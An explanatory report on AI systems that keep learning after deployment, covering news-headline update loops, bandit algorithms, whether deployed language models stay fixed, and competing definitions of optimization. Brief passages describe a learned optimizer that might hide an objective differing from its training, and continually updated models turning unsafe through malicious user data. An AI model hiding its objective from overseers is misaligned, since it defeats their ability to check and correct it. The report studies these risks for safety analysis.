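# AI systems that keep learning after deployment: when the training loop is part of the running system

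## What does it mean for a deployed model to keep learning?

An online learning deployment consists of an AI system in use and a process that changes the system in response to that use. News sites, video services and advertising networks run these deployments, and a few companies now do the same with language models. In the more familiar arrangement, a company builds and tests a model, then serves the same fixed model to everybody.

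A neural network consists of many simple units, and each connection between them has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news site Transformer, describes how the weights start out random and how training adjusts them until the outputs become useful. The developer saves the weights to a file, and each saved version is called a checkpoint. Developers test a checkpoint, often train it some more and test it again. At some point they freeze it, and every request from then on uses the same weights. If a user tells a chatbot that its last answer was good, the remark can influence the rest of that conversation, because the model receives the conversation so far as input, but it doesn't change the weights.

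In an online learning deployment the remark, or the click, can go back into the system and change what the next person gets.

### The update loop

Suppose a news site has two possible headlines for a story, "Council passes budget" and "What the new budget does to your bus fare", and the editors want the one that more readers will click. An update loop finds it by repeating five steps: act, log, score, update and release. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a working example, a Microsoft system called the Decision Service that arranged stories on the MSN homepage. The paper counts four stages because it includes scoring in logging. Scoring is listed separately here because it is the step where somebody decides what counts as success.

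The loop starts when a reader opens the page and the system has to choose what to show. The rule that turns what the system has observed into an output is its policy. A policy can be as crude as "show everyone the bus-fare headline", or it can use information about the reader. MSN's policy used location for everybody, plus demographics and past clicks for people who had logged in. The number of possible policies grows quickly. Two headlines and ten kinds of reader already allow 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, policies. This is why Microsoft's *Multiworld Testing* treats the task as a search over policies and not only over stories.

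Each page view gives information only about the headline shown. If the first ten readers happen to ignore the budget headline and the policy then drops it, no later click can correct the mistake. So the system has to use some page views for exploration, which means choosing an option that may be worse to learn how good it is. MSN's system picked an article at random on a third of requests and followed its current policy on the rest.

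For every page view, the system then logs the information it had about the reader, the headline it showed, the probability of choosing that headline, and whether the reader clicked. Engineers need the probability to correct for how often the policy shows each headline. Suppose the policy shows the bus-fare headline nine times in ten and the budget headline once in ten. A click on the budget headline then counts as ten clicks (one divided by its probability), and a click on the bus-fare headline counts as about 1.1. Dividing each headline's weighted total by the total number of page views estimates the click rate it would have had if every reader had seen it. The same arithmetic can estimate how a whole policy would perform, even if it has never run.

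Logging goes wrong easily. MSN's editors sometimes locked a breaking story into place, and a log that listed that story as the algorithm's choice would give it the wrong probability. Clicks also take time to arrive. A clickbait headline that draws clicks quickly looks better at first than a headline that draws them slowly, so MSN's system held every record for ten minutes before learning from it.

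Scoring turns the reader's response into a number, the reward signal, which the update is designed to increase. MSN used clicks. Another site might use minutes spent reading or new subscriptions, and a different headline could then win with the same readers. Nothing inside the loop compares the number with what the editors care about, but Agarwal and colleagues made a comparison from outside. In one section of the homepage, the click rate rose by more than 25% over two weeks, measured against the editors' ordering, while sessions per user and average session length held steady or improved. They concluded that clicks lined up with longer-term goals in this case. That is some reassurance, but sessions and their length also measure how much people use the site, not whether they came away better informed.

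The update uses the scores to change the policy. With two headlines and no information about readers, dividing each headline's clicks by its views is enough. Arc XP's *How Does Content Testing Select a Winner?*, the documentation for a headline-testing tool, gives an example in which one headline has 50 clicks from 100 views and scores 0.5, and another has 40 clicks from 50 views and scores 0.8. The tool combines that rate with a second score for exploration to decide what to show next. MSN's system instead adjusted the weights of a small model, and each saved set of weights was a checkpoint in the same sense as before.

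Data are on-policy when the version being trained is the version that generated them. In a running loop, this is a matter of degree. MSN's system released a new version every five minutes but held each record for ten minutes before learning from it, so by then the version that generated the record was about two releases old.

Finally, the site releases the new version. The next readers' clicks enter the log, and the cycle repeats with data that the new version helped shape.

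Many newsrooms choose headlines with a simpler method, the A/B test. The site divides readers at random between two versions, waits, and compares the results. In the New York Times's description, quoted in *How the New York Times A/B tests their headlines* (2021), half the readers see each headline for about half an hour, and then the Times uses the one that attracted more of them. Yahoo's front page worked the same way, according to *A Batched Multi-Armed Bandit Approach to News Headline Testing* (2019), with equal traffic to every headline during the test and all later traffic to the winner. Such a test goes through the five steps once and stops. If the news changes in the afternoon, the morning's winner stays up. Agarwal and colleagues saw breaking stories change the interests of many MSN readers at once, which is a good reason to keep the loop running. The usual tool for this is a bandit,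 an algorithm that repeatedly picks one option, sees only that option's result, and shifts towards the options that do better.

### How deployments differ

Two deployments can share all five steps and still differ in important ways, including how often the loop runs, what the update changes, and how much people decide before a new version reaches anyone.

The fastest loops can update after every response. The Decision Service needed about seven seconds to take in an event and return a policy trained on it, although MSN opted for five minutes. Parse.ly's *How Headline Testing works* describes a commercial tool that reallocates traffic among up to ten headlines as results come in. Large language models update much more slowly. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) puts the update cycle for deployed models at weeks to months, with the provider making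 updates centrally rather than after each conversation. A fast loop is useful on a news site, where readers may lose interest in a story by evening, but it also responds just as quickly to a burst of accidental or malicious clicks.

The part of a system that changes as it learns can be as small as a table. Arc XP's *Getting started with content testing and Bandito* describes a tool that tracks two counts for each headline, how often the site served it and how often readers clicked. An editor can look at those counts and see roughly why the tool prefers one headline. Nobody can do that with the weights of a large neural network, which are billions of numbers with no plain meaning individually. An update may change all the weights, or engineers may keep most of them fixed and train a small part, which lowers the risk of damaging the model's existing abilities.

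A system can also learn by changing the model's input instead of its weights. The agents in *Learning on the Job* (2026) have frozen weights and learn from feedback in deployment, some of them by using a store of material that persists between tasks. The system can therefore behave differently with the same weights. *Learning, Fast and Slow*, a paper on combining the two approaches, describes adaptation through the model's input as fast and requiring few resources, but says that alone it typically can't match the gains from changing the weights.

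People can step in at several points. MSN's editors chose the few dozen articles that the system could rank, and they could lock a story in place. At the New York Times, the test determines the winning headline, but editors have a say in which headlines are tested. Carla Correa, the paper's social strategy editor, said in ProPublica's *Breaking the Black Box* that staff push back on headlines they think are misleading. Control over individual releases is harder to keep when they are frequent. One release every five minutes comes to 288 a day, too many for editors to read, so any checking has to be automatic. The Decision Service could estimate how a candidate policy would have performed before any reader was exposed to it, and Agarwal and colleagues suggested rolling a policy back if its performance strayed too far from what the previous best would have achieved.

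Language model providers have had time for slower evaluation before release. In a 2023 statement, which a user quotes in the forum thread *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, OpenAI said it looked at many evaluation metrics before deciding whether to release a new model, and that some tasks might get worse even when most metrics improved.

### Are large language models still fixed?

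As of November 2026, deployed models mostly stay fixed after release. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states most clearly that the company does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model name and releases updated versions under new names. The page is recent enough to mention Claude Fable 5.2, which came out on 9 November. OpenAI's *Changelog* also lists new models under new names. In it, the general name "gpt-5.6" is a pointer that sends requests to a specific model, GPT-5.6 Sol. When a company moves a pointer like that, its customers get a different model even though no model has changed.

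Google's latest models fit the pattern too. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists three Gemini 4 releases from that month, each with its own identifier. Separate identifiers suggest that each release's weights stay fixed, though an explicit promise not to change them would be stronger evidence.

The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network trained on something new tends to lose some of what it could do before. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives this as the reason current language models are largely static. Researchers are working hard on the problem under the name continual learning, which means a model's ability to keep acquiring knowledge throughout its life. Transformer reported that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, expected a satisfying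 solution in 2026. Anthropic's public models still ran on fixed weights in November 2026, though laboratories may have had other systems working internally.

A model's behaviour can change slightly even when its weights are fixed. Anthropic warns that changes to the software around a model, such as safety classifiers and request routing, occasionally produce minor differences in what users see.

Users don't stay with any one model for long, either. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (2026) reports that Vercel, whose gateway passes requests from software teams to AI models, found that use of a model has a half-life of about six weeks. A series of releases at that pace is a slow update loop only if people's use of each version feeds the training of the next. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's site,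 criticizes laboratories for throwing this experience away and training on artificial tasks instead. The essay argues for changing the practice rather than surveying it, and there are already exceptions. Meta and the maker of the code editor Cursor have both updated language models from what their users do.

### What a safety test refers to

Much of the trust people place in AI models depends on the weights staying fixed. Gabe Goodhart, an architect of AI systems at IBM, described the expectation in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*: "If it worked yesterday, it should work today." *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a paper on models that update their own weights, lists what a released checkpoint accumulates during its working life, including a benchmark report, integration tests, a review by people who tried to make it misbehave, and increasingly an outside body's sign-off. All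 of these refer to one particular set of weights, so once the weights change, they describe, strictly speaking, a different model.

Goemans and colleagues observe that developers' safety frameworks and many regulatory efforts also concentrate on what happens before deployment. A model that was safe when tested could become unsafe if it kept learning, either because malicious users fed it bad data or because later training accidentally weakened its earlier safety training. *Are we in a continual learning overhang*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar point about work that assumes frozen weights in technical alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend.

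Suppose a team spends thirty days testing a model and finds that it does not mislead its users. If the weights are fixed, the finding applies to the model people are using, at least as far as the tests reached. If the model is updated on MSN's schedule, the version the team tested will be 8,640 releases old by the time they finish. Perhaps nothing important will have changed, but the team can't tell from its results, because it tested one checkpoint and the training process keeps replacing it. It is therefore an open question how much of the safety argument for that checkpoint carries over to the process.

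## Is the optimizer the model, or the model plus its update loop?

An engineer could examine a recommender's current checkpoint and find nothing in it that optimizes for clicks, even though the site using it gets better at attracting clicks every week. The improvement comes from the checkpoint together with the process that keeps replacing it. Whether this larger system counts as an optimizer depends on the definition, and researchers have proposed several that lead to different answers.

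### Definitions based on internal workings

On one definition, a system optimizes an objective to the extent that the objective comes out much higher than it would if the system were absent or did something random. Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* gives two counterexamples. A bottle cap makes water far more likely to stay in the bottle, but the cap is only a rigid object that optimizes nothing, even though somebody optimized its shape. Similarly, Filan would earn no money without his liver, so his bank balance would be much lower, yet it seems wrong to say that his liver is optimizing his bank balance.

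Filan later realized that the definition also misses some optimizers. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, he constructs examples by adapting a thought experiment from the philosophy of moral responsibility. A similar case would be a headline tool with an equally good spare that starts up whenever the main tool stops. Removing the main tool would not change the results, even though it was doing all the optimizing.

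Filan thinks a better definition should refer to what happens inside a system, so that someone could check the source code without running it. He counts gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts numbers in the direction that raises a score, as optimization because he can see that each step improves the score a little. In a later review of his post, he wrote that as far as he knew, nobody had found a general definition of this kind.

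*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans, policies or the like for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. The paper motivates this definition with the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle without running any such search. Training algorithms are optimizers because they search through possible weights. The networks they produce usually aren't, but a network could learn to run a search of its own, and the paper calls such a network a mesa-optimizer. Its objective might differ from the one used in training, and the paper considers the possibility that the network would hide the difference.

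One step in Hubinger and colleagues' reasoning depends on training ending. They point out that a network's outputs then depend only on the network as trained, and no longer on the training objective. In an update loop, training continues and the reward signal keeps influencing what users will see next week, so a network that does no searching itself can still be part of a process that searches.

Abram Demski thinks a definition based on search leaves out too much. *Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) separates two kinds of optimization. In selection, a process tries many candidates, gets feedback on each and outputs the best, and only that output matters. In control, a process steers a single course of events and can't go back. His standard example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which has sensors, a way to steer and one flight. Thermostats are also controllers. A chess program is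 a controller during a game, but it uses selection to choose each move, searching through many possible ones.

Demski classes bandits as control because every trial has real consequences. If a site shows a bad headline to learn how bad it is, it loses clicks. A loop that refits a model on yesterday's log combines selection and control. Within each refit, the algorithm selects among possible weights and can try any number of them. Across refits, the loop steers one website with one set of readers, who can't be reset. Demski doesn't offer a formal definition, and he ends his essay suspecting that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system instead of two kinds of system. He thinks something could optimize powerfully as a controller without any internal search, and that the result might be badly misaligned even though nothing had planned it.

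### Definitions based on a response to change

Another approach is to disturb a system and see what happens. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) applies this to whole physical systems, including both the part that seems to be optimizing and the part it works on. It defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move towards a set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set of starting configurations, called the basin of attraction. The system must also keep moving towards the same targets when something disturbs it.

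One of Flint's examples is a short program that finds the square root of two by starting with a guess of 1.0 and repeatedly correcting it. If somebody overwrites the guess while the program is running, the program corrects the new value and arrives at the same answer. Billiard balls don't qualify as an optimizer, because moving one while they are bouncing around changes where they come to rest. The bottle cap doesn't qualify either, because its basin is no larger than its target set, and a water molecule that gets out of the bottle has no tendency to go back in. Flint thinks asking whether the liver is an optimizer is like asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. The whole system has the property, and the question about the part may have no answer.

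*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost, but a rock that happens to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider.

Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3. If the experimenter starts putting the cheese on the right only one time in ten, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse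 that has had enough runs to learn this will start to go left. A single unlucky slip doesn't test this, because the change has to last and the mouse needs a way to find out about it.

Kenton and colleagues use a related experiment to identify what an agent is optimizing for. For example, a news site's editors might want clicks because clicks lead to subscriptions. If we break that connection, so that clicks bring no subscriptions, and then change which headline attracts more clicks, a tool that learns from clicks will adapt as before. This shows that its objective is clicks, and that subscriptions were only something the editors hoped would follow.

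The thermostat is a harder case. Suppose somebody replaces a room's heater with a cooler. The thermostat will still switch the cooler on when the room is cold, making the room colder, so by this definition the thermostat isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts a policy towards actions that earn reward. When training stops, the frozen policy generally won't adapt if the effects of its actions change, so the policy alone is generally not an agent, but the policy and its training process together are. They think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

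For a thermostat, that process happened in a design office and ended years ago. In an online learning deployment, it may be a scheduled job on the same servers as the model, so it can be counted as part of the system without counting any people.

The thermostat also shows that resisting disturbance and adapting are different abilities. If somebody opens a window, the thermostat, heater and room return to the set temperature, as Flint's definition requires, but the same equipment fails the adaptation test. Similarly, a script that put a news site's bus-fare headline back on top whenever anyone moved it would resist disturbance, but it would keep doing so even after readers lost interest in the story.

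### What changes if readers change their minds?

Suppose 10,000 people an hour open the news site, and 8% of those who see the bus-fare headline click on it, compared with 4% for "Council passes budget". At noon the preferences reverse, and nobody at the site notices. In the adaptation test, we look at what changes without human help.

If the site uses a frozen ranking table with the bus-fare headline on top, it gets 800 clicks an hour in the morning and 400 in the afternoon. It will keep getting 400 until a person replaces the table.

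Now suppose that a scheduled job refits the table every hour from the previous hour's log, and that the site shows the lower-ranked headline to one reader in ten as exploration. Exploration lowers the morning total slightly, to 760 clicks an hour. Between noon and one o'clock the total drops to 440, with 360 clicks from 9,000 views of the bus-fare headline and 80 from 1,000 views of the other. At one o'clock the job compares the two click rates, 4% and 8%, and puts the budget headline on top, and clicks return to 760 an hour. Neither part looks much like an optimizer, since the table stores an order and the job divides clicks by views and sorts the results.

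How well the loop adapts depends on details such as exploration and how far back its data goes. Without exploration, the job would have no evidence that the budget headline had become more popular. If the job used every click since noon the previous day, the old evidence would outweigh the new until noon the next day.

A two-option bandit can start to shift its traffic within the hour, though its speed depends on how heavily it counts old results. A frozen language model that writes the site's headlines will keep producing the same sorts of headlines from the same instructions. If an editor adds the afternoon's click figures to the instructions, the headlines might improve, but the editor has done the adapting. If a script adds the figures automatically, the model and the script together can pass the test without any change to the model's weights.

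The table below applies each definition to these cases. The verdicts are this report's own, except that Demski classes bandits as control and the verdict on frozen policies comes from Kenton and colleagues. Filan has no finished definition, so his row uses his suggestion to look for workings that improve an objective.

| Definition | Frozen ranking table | Table refitted hourly | Two-option bandit | Frozen language model |
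|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filan: workings that improve an objective | No, like the bottle cap | The refitting job, not the table | Yes | Hard to tell |
| Hubinger and colleagues: internal search with an explicit objective | No | The job, if it compares candidate tables | Borderline | Possible, hard to verify |
| Demski: selection or control | Neither | Selection in each refit, control over the day | Control | Control within a conversation at most |
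| Flint: returns to a small target set | No | Yes, together with its readers | Yes, together with its readers | Not alone, but perhaps together with a task |
| Kenton and colleagues: adapts if its actions have new effects | No | Yes, if the job is included | Yes | Generally no, unless training is included |

At 12:30, the hourly table is the same kind of object as the frozen one, an ordered list of headlines. Every definition still separates the two cases, because the difference is in the scheduled job that updates the hourly table. Hubinger and colleagues say that a model which stores a separate answer for every input can never be a mesa-optimizer, and a ranking table is close to that. A safety review that looked for internal search in the table would correctly find none at any hour, but that finding would apply only to the table.

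The bandit is a borderline case for their definition because it is doubtful whether comparing two numbers and picking the larger one counts as search. A commenter under Filan's post argues that UCB, a well-known bandit algorithm, seems like an optimization algorithm even to someone who understands it completely and could rebuild it. Under the definitions based on change, the bandit is an optimizer whether or not that comparison counts as search.

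The language model is the hardest of the four. Flint says that a network that identifies faces in images is an AI system but not an optimizing system, and a language model that answers a single question seems similar. But if the same model is working on a program until all the tests pass, and somebody breaks part of the code, the model may well repair it. The model and the code together then behave like an optimizing system until the task ends. It is difficult to establish whether the network also searches internally. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues attributed this difficulty to researchers' limited ability to interpret networks and the lack of a general, precise definition of "optimizer".

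A language model in an update loop could therefore involve two optimizers with different objectives and speeds. Search inside the network can respond to a new situation immediately, but the loop can change the network only after feedback comes in. For the hourly table, all the optimizing happens in the loop.

### Objections

Flint's phrase "a small set of target configurations" is vague because he doesn't say how small. A review published with his essay objects that goals usually come in degrees, so ranking outcomes from worse to better fits them more closely than dividing outcomes into targets and everything else. Flint partly concedes this in his example of a person trying to make money, noting that a bank balance has no upper limit, so the goal has no fixed end point.

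Counting how many times a process halves the space of possibilities, as Hubinger and colleagues do, removes some of the vagueness. Choosing one of two headlines is a single halving. Choosing an order for ten headlines takes almost 22, because there are 3,628,800 possible orders. The count measures how narrow a choice is, not how much it matters, since a single halving could decide whether a site shows somebody a dangerous diet. For a system with a graded objective like clicks, a more useful measure is how much of a loss the system recovers and how quickly. At the next refit, the hourly table recovered everything it had lost.

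The system's boundary can also look arbitrary, because somebody has to decide whether the refitting job is part of the system, and the answer changes with that decision. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or an objective depends on which variables the analyst includes, and that describing a system more coarsely may affect whether the analysis identifies an agent at all. They advise choosing variables that matter to the question and that somebody could measure and change.

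An analyst who draws the boundary badly can reach a false conclusion about safety. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a standard two-part design in reinforcement learning. The critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and its only aim is to be accurate. The actor takes whichever action the critic rates highest. An analyst who treats the critic as the only agent will conclude that the system isn't trying to influence the reward. Kenton and colleagues say this is wrong, because the two parts together are trying to influence it. The headline system has the same two parts. The job only estimates click rates and the page only shows whichever headline is at the top of the table, but together they raise the number of clicks.

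The same mistake is possible with real safety proposals. A group that included Tom Everitt had suggested that a recommender could maximize the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of actual clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues reply that this depends on where the predictions come from. If engineers fit them to past user data, as is common, then a change in how people react to recommendations will change the predictions, and the new predictions will change the policy. The design looks safe if the analysis leaves out this fitting step, even though the policy adapts to the way its recommendations influence people. The earlier proposal was probably meant for predictions from another source, but its diagram didn't distinguish between the two.

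So the optimizer's boundary should depend on the question. Studying the checkpoint is enough to find out how a model will answer a particular prompt today, but finding out what will happen to users over the next month if nobody intervenes requires studying everything that runs automatically, including the log, the refitting job and the release step.

The broadest objection is that these definitions include far too much. Any company that revises its products when sales fall would pass the adaptation test, and Kenton and colleagues' first example of an agent is a firm. The reviewer of Flint's essay argues that if optimization is all that matters, then bacteria are optimizing for infection and runaway global warming is optimizing for higher temperatures, yet these need very different remedies from AI. The reviewer proposes that agency is optimization plus learning, meaning the ability to steer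 towards an outcome in many possible worlds without knowing beforehand which one is real. Update loops meet this stricter standard in a small way. Whether readers prefer bus fares or budgets, the hourly table ends up with the headline they prefer on top, without anyone having to enter that preference.

Companies do meet the definition, and it seems better to accept that than to look for one that excludes them. Flint treats optimization as a matter of degree, with some systems able to withstand many more kinds of disturbance than others. Update loops also differ from ordinary product revision in degree, most obviously in speed. A company that revises a product once a year leaves time for customers to complain and for staff to notice problems, whereas MSN's system released a new policy every five minutes.

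Loops also differ in how many of their steps run without a person. A headline test at the New York Times ends when it has a winner, so somebody has to start the next one. The hourly table updates automatically, which can undo an editor's work. When an editor moves a misleading headline down by hand, the next refit will move it back up if it still gets more clicks. To make the correction last, the editor has to lock the headline in place, as MSN's editors could, or change the reward signal.

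Human involvement slows a loop down, but it changes the loop's direction only if people can apply a standard that the reward signal leaves out. A manager who approves every new ranking after checking that clicks went up does what a script could do. The Times staff who object to a misleading headline are using their own judgement about what is misleading, which clicks don't measure. The same distinction applies to a language model whose developer trains it on user feedback and releases a new version every few months. If users begin to prefer shorter answers, the developer can ask whether the next version will give shorter answers without anybody having decided that it should.

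## What is the simplest deployed system that optimizes its users?

The simplest is probably a bandit algorithm, which can run on a table with two counts for each option. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old nickname for a slot machine. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) explains it with the story of a gambler whose machine has several arms that pay out at different rates, which the gambler can learn only by pulling the arms.

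In *LOLA* (2024), a paper on headline testing, a bandit algorithm chooses which headline to show for an article. Each headline is an arm, each page view is a pull, and each click is a payout. The algorithm optimizes its users in the sense that it gets them to click more, though it may or may not change what they want.

### Feedback and regret

In each round, the algorithm picks an option, receives a reward (1 for a click and 0 otherwise) and updates its counts. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) emphasizes that the algorithm learns nothing about the options it didn't pick.

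Russo and colleagues show how an algorithm that always chooses the option with the highest estimated success rate can get stuck, using three options that succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. The algorithm starts with an estimate of 50% for each. If it tries the worst option first and succeeds twice, it will keep choosing that option, because its estimate will settle at about 70%, which is still higher than the 50% estimate for the others.

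Researchers measure the cost of such mistakes as regret, the expected reward from always choosing the best option minus the expected reward from the algorithm's own choices. If the best option has an average reward of μ\*, and the option chosen in round t has an average reward of μ(a<sub>t</sub>), the regret after T rounds is

R(T) = T × μ\* − E[μ(a<sub>1</sub>) + μ(a<sub>2</sub>) + … + μ(a<sub>T</sub>)]

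where E means the expected value. Showing a headline with a 5% click rate when a 6% headline is available adds 0.01 to the regret, or one lost click per hundred views.

### Deciding when to explore

Epsilon-greedy is the crudest way to explore. With a small probability ε (epsilon), the algorithm picks an option at random, and otherwise it picks the one with the best average so far. If ε never changes, regret keeps growing in proportion to the number of rounds, because the algorithm keeps trying options even after the results show they are probably bad. The survey *Online Learning* (2018) describes reducing ε over time at a suitable rate, so that regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

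Upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms add a bonus to each option's average reward and pick the option with the highest total. The bonus shrinks as data on an option accumulate, so the algorithms explore options whose rewards are uncertain. In the version that Li and colleagues tested, the bonus is α/√n, where n is the number of times the algorithm has chosen the option and α sets how much it explores. Suppose α is 1, the bus-fare headline has a 6% click rate after 10,000 views, and the budget headline has 5% after 400. Their totals are 6% + 1% = 7% and 5% + 5% = 10%, so the algorithm shows the budget headline. If that headline's click rate stays at 5%, more views will shrink its bonus, and the bus-fare headline will soon have the higher total.

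Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, uses random draws instead of a bonus. The algorithm keeps a probability distribution over each option's success rate, draws one rate from each distribution, and picks the option with the highest draw. For clicks, a beta distribution is convenient because its two parameters are just the number of clicks plus one and the number of views without a click plus one. Draws will usually fall between about 3% and 12% for a headline with 6 clicks from 100 views, and between 5.5% and 6.5% for one with 600 clicks from 10,000 views.

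Russo and colleagues illustrate the advantage of Thompson sampling over epsilon-greedy with three options. Two have had a thousand trials each, with success rates of 60% and 40%. The third has had only a few trials, and its estimated success rate is also 40%. Epsilon-greedy explores the second and third options equally, although the second has almost no chance of being the best. Thompson sampling picks the three options with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18.

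### What happens when the click rates swap?

Suppose the budget headline has a click rate of 5% and the bus-fare headline 6%, and the site uses epsilon-greedy with ε at 10%. Once the system has learned which is better, it shows the bus-fare headline on 90% of visits and picks between the two at random on the other 10%, so the bus-fare headline gets about 95% of visits and the budget headline 5%. A million visits then produce 950,000 × 0.06 + 50,000 × 0.05 = 59,500 clicks, 500 fewer than if every reader had seen the better headline. An A/B test with equal traffic would lose 5,000 clicks per million visits for as long as it ran.

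Learning is slow when click rates are this close. After 10,000 visits, the budget headline may have had only 500 views, so the chance error in its measured click rate would be about one percentage point, as large as the gap between the headlines. After 100,000 visits, the error is about 0.3 points, and the system will usually rank the headlines correctly.

Suppose the rates swap after a million visits, so that the budget headline gets 6% and the bus-fare headline 5%. If the system averages over its whole history, it will take another million visits for the two measured click rates to meet, at 5.5%. Until then, the system shows the worse headline on 95% of visits and loses 9,500 clicks as a result. Once the budget headline is ahead, its average rises quickly because it has relatively few old views.

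The system recovers faster if it forgets old visits. If it uses only the last 100,000 visits, the averages become equal after 50,000 visits, and the system loses 475 clicks because of the swap. Using only the last 10,000 visits would make it react ten times faster, but those visits would include only about 500 views of the losing headline, so the system would often choose the wrong headline by chance even when nothing had changed.

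*On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2008) analyses UCB algorithms that discount old results in this way, either by using a fixed window or by giving them less weight. It also proves that if an algorithm's regret grows only logarithmically when the rates are fixed, its regret must grow at least as fast as T/log T when the rates can jump, which is nearly proportional to the number of rounds, T. Such an algorithm almost never shows the losing headline, so it can take a long time to detect that the headline has improved.

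The Decision Service handled this on the MSN homepage by resetting its learning rate every day so that new data would count for more. To test what would happen without updates, Agarwal and colleagues trained a policy on one day of MSN data and froze it. On the second day it achieved 73% of the click rate of a policy trained on that day's data, and on the third day only 46%. Some newer systems still lack a remedy. *Hierarchical Contextual Uplift Bandits for Catalog Personalization* (2026) describes a bandit that personalized part of a fantasy-sports catalogue for over six million users, but leaves windows and discounting to future work.

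### Choosing for different readers

An average can hide large differences between readers. Suppose half the site's readers use phones and half use desktops. The budget headline gets clicks from 8% of phone readers and 2% of desktop readers, while the bus-fare headline gets clicks from 5% and 7%. The overall rates are still 5% and 6%, so a bandit that ignores the device will settle on the bus-fare headline, and its click rate will approach 6%. Showing each group the headline it clicks more often would raise the rate to 7.5%.

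A contextual bandit can learn to do this because it observes some features of the situation before each choice. In the preface to *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, Slivkins (2019) describes contextual bandits as problems in which the observable context explains all the change in rewards. If every reader's taste changes overnight and no feature records the change, the system still needs some way to forget old data.

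Li and colleagues introduced a widely used algorithm of this kind, LinUCB. It describes a reader with a list of numbers, x, and predicts the reader's chance of clicking on article a as a weighted sum of those numbers. Each article has its own weights, θ<sub>a</sub>. LinUCB shows the article with the highest score:

score(a) = x<sup>T</sup>θ<sub>a</sub> + α√(x<sup>T</sup>A<sub>a</sub><sup>−1</sup>x)

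The first term is the predicted click rate. The second is an exploration bonus based on the matrix A<sub>a</sub>, a running record of the kinds of readers who have already seen the article. The bonus is large if few similar readers have seen it. With no information about readers, x is the number 1 and A<sub>a</sub> is n + 1, so the bonus becomes α/√(n + 1), almost the same as in ordinary UCB. If x records only whether the reader is on a phone or a desktop, LinUCB keeps separate tallies for the two groups.

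Li and colleagues tested LinUCB on data from Yahoo's front page. In May 2009, Yahoo had shown a random sample of visitors articles chosen at random from a pool that editors maintained. The researchers tuned each algorithm on one day of these records, about 4.7 million events, and evaluated it on a week of about 36 million. They ran each algorithm through the week's log one event at a time, and it picked an article for each. If the pick matched the article Yahoo had shown, they kept the event and updated the algorithm with it; otherwise they skipped it. Because Yahoo had chosen the articles at random, the kept events were a fair sample, provided that visits were independent. This means assuming that the article shown at one visit didn't affect what the reader did at the next.

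LinUCB's click rate was 12.5% higher than that of a baseline epsilon-greedy algorithm that used no information about readers. Most of this gain seems to have come from the information about readers, since epsilon-greedy with the same features gained 10.8%. These figures exclude clicks lost to exploration. On the traffic used for learning, LinUCB was 24.2% above the baseline and epsilon-greedy with features was 1.2% below it, so the better exploration rule mainly reduced the number of clicks lost during learning. It also helped when data were scarce. With only 1% of the data, a version of LinUCB that shared some weights across articles beat the baseline by 20.1%.

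### Evaluating policies that have never run

Yahoo's log was easy to reuse because every article had an equal chance. Logs from a running bandit are lopsided, and the Decision Service corrected for this with the logged probabilities, a method called inverse propensity weighting. For a log of N events, the estimated reward of a policy π is

V(π) = (1/N) × Σ 1{π(x<sub>t</sub>) = a<sub>t</sub>} × r<sub>t</sub> / p<sub>t</sub>

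Here x<sub>t</sub> is the context, a<sub>t</sub> the option the system chose, r<sub>t</sub> the reward and p<sub>t</sub> the probability of that choice. The term in braces is 1 if the new policy would have made the same choice and 0 if not.

Suppose the epsilon-greedy system has logged 100,000 visits while showing the bus-fare headline 95% of the time, and an engineer wants to evaluate a policy that shows the budget headline on phones and the bus-fare headline on desktops. Of the 50,000 phone readers, 2,500 saw the budget headline and 200 clicked. Each of those clicks counts as 1/0.05 = 20, for a total of 4,000. Of the 50,000 desktop readers, 47,500 saw the bus-fare headline and 3,325 clicked, which counts as 3,325/0.95 = 3,500. Together that is 7,500 clicks from 100,000 visits, or 7.5%, which is the right answer even though the policy has never run. Without the probabilities, the engineer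 could only average over the records that match the policy, which would give 7.05% because nearly all of them come from desktops.

Rare choices make the estimate noisy. If MSN had 30 articles to choose from and picked one at random a third of the time, the least favoured article would have a probability of about 1.1%, and a single click on it would count as about 90 clicks. An option the system never tries has no estimate. Wrong probabilities are a bigger problem. When Agarwal and colleagues simulated editors overriding 10% of the system's choices, the trained policy's estimated performance was off by a factor of three.

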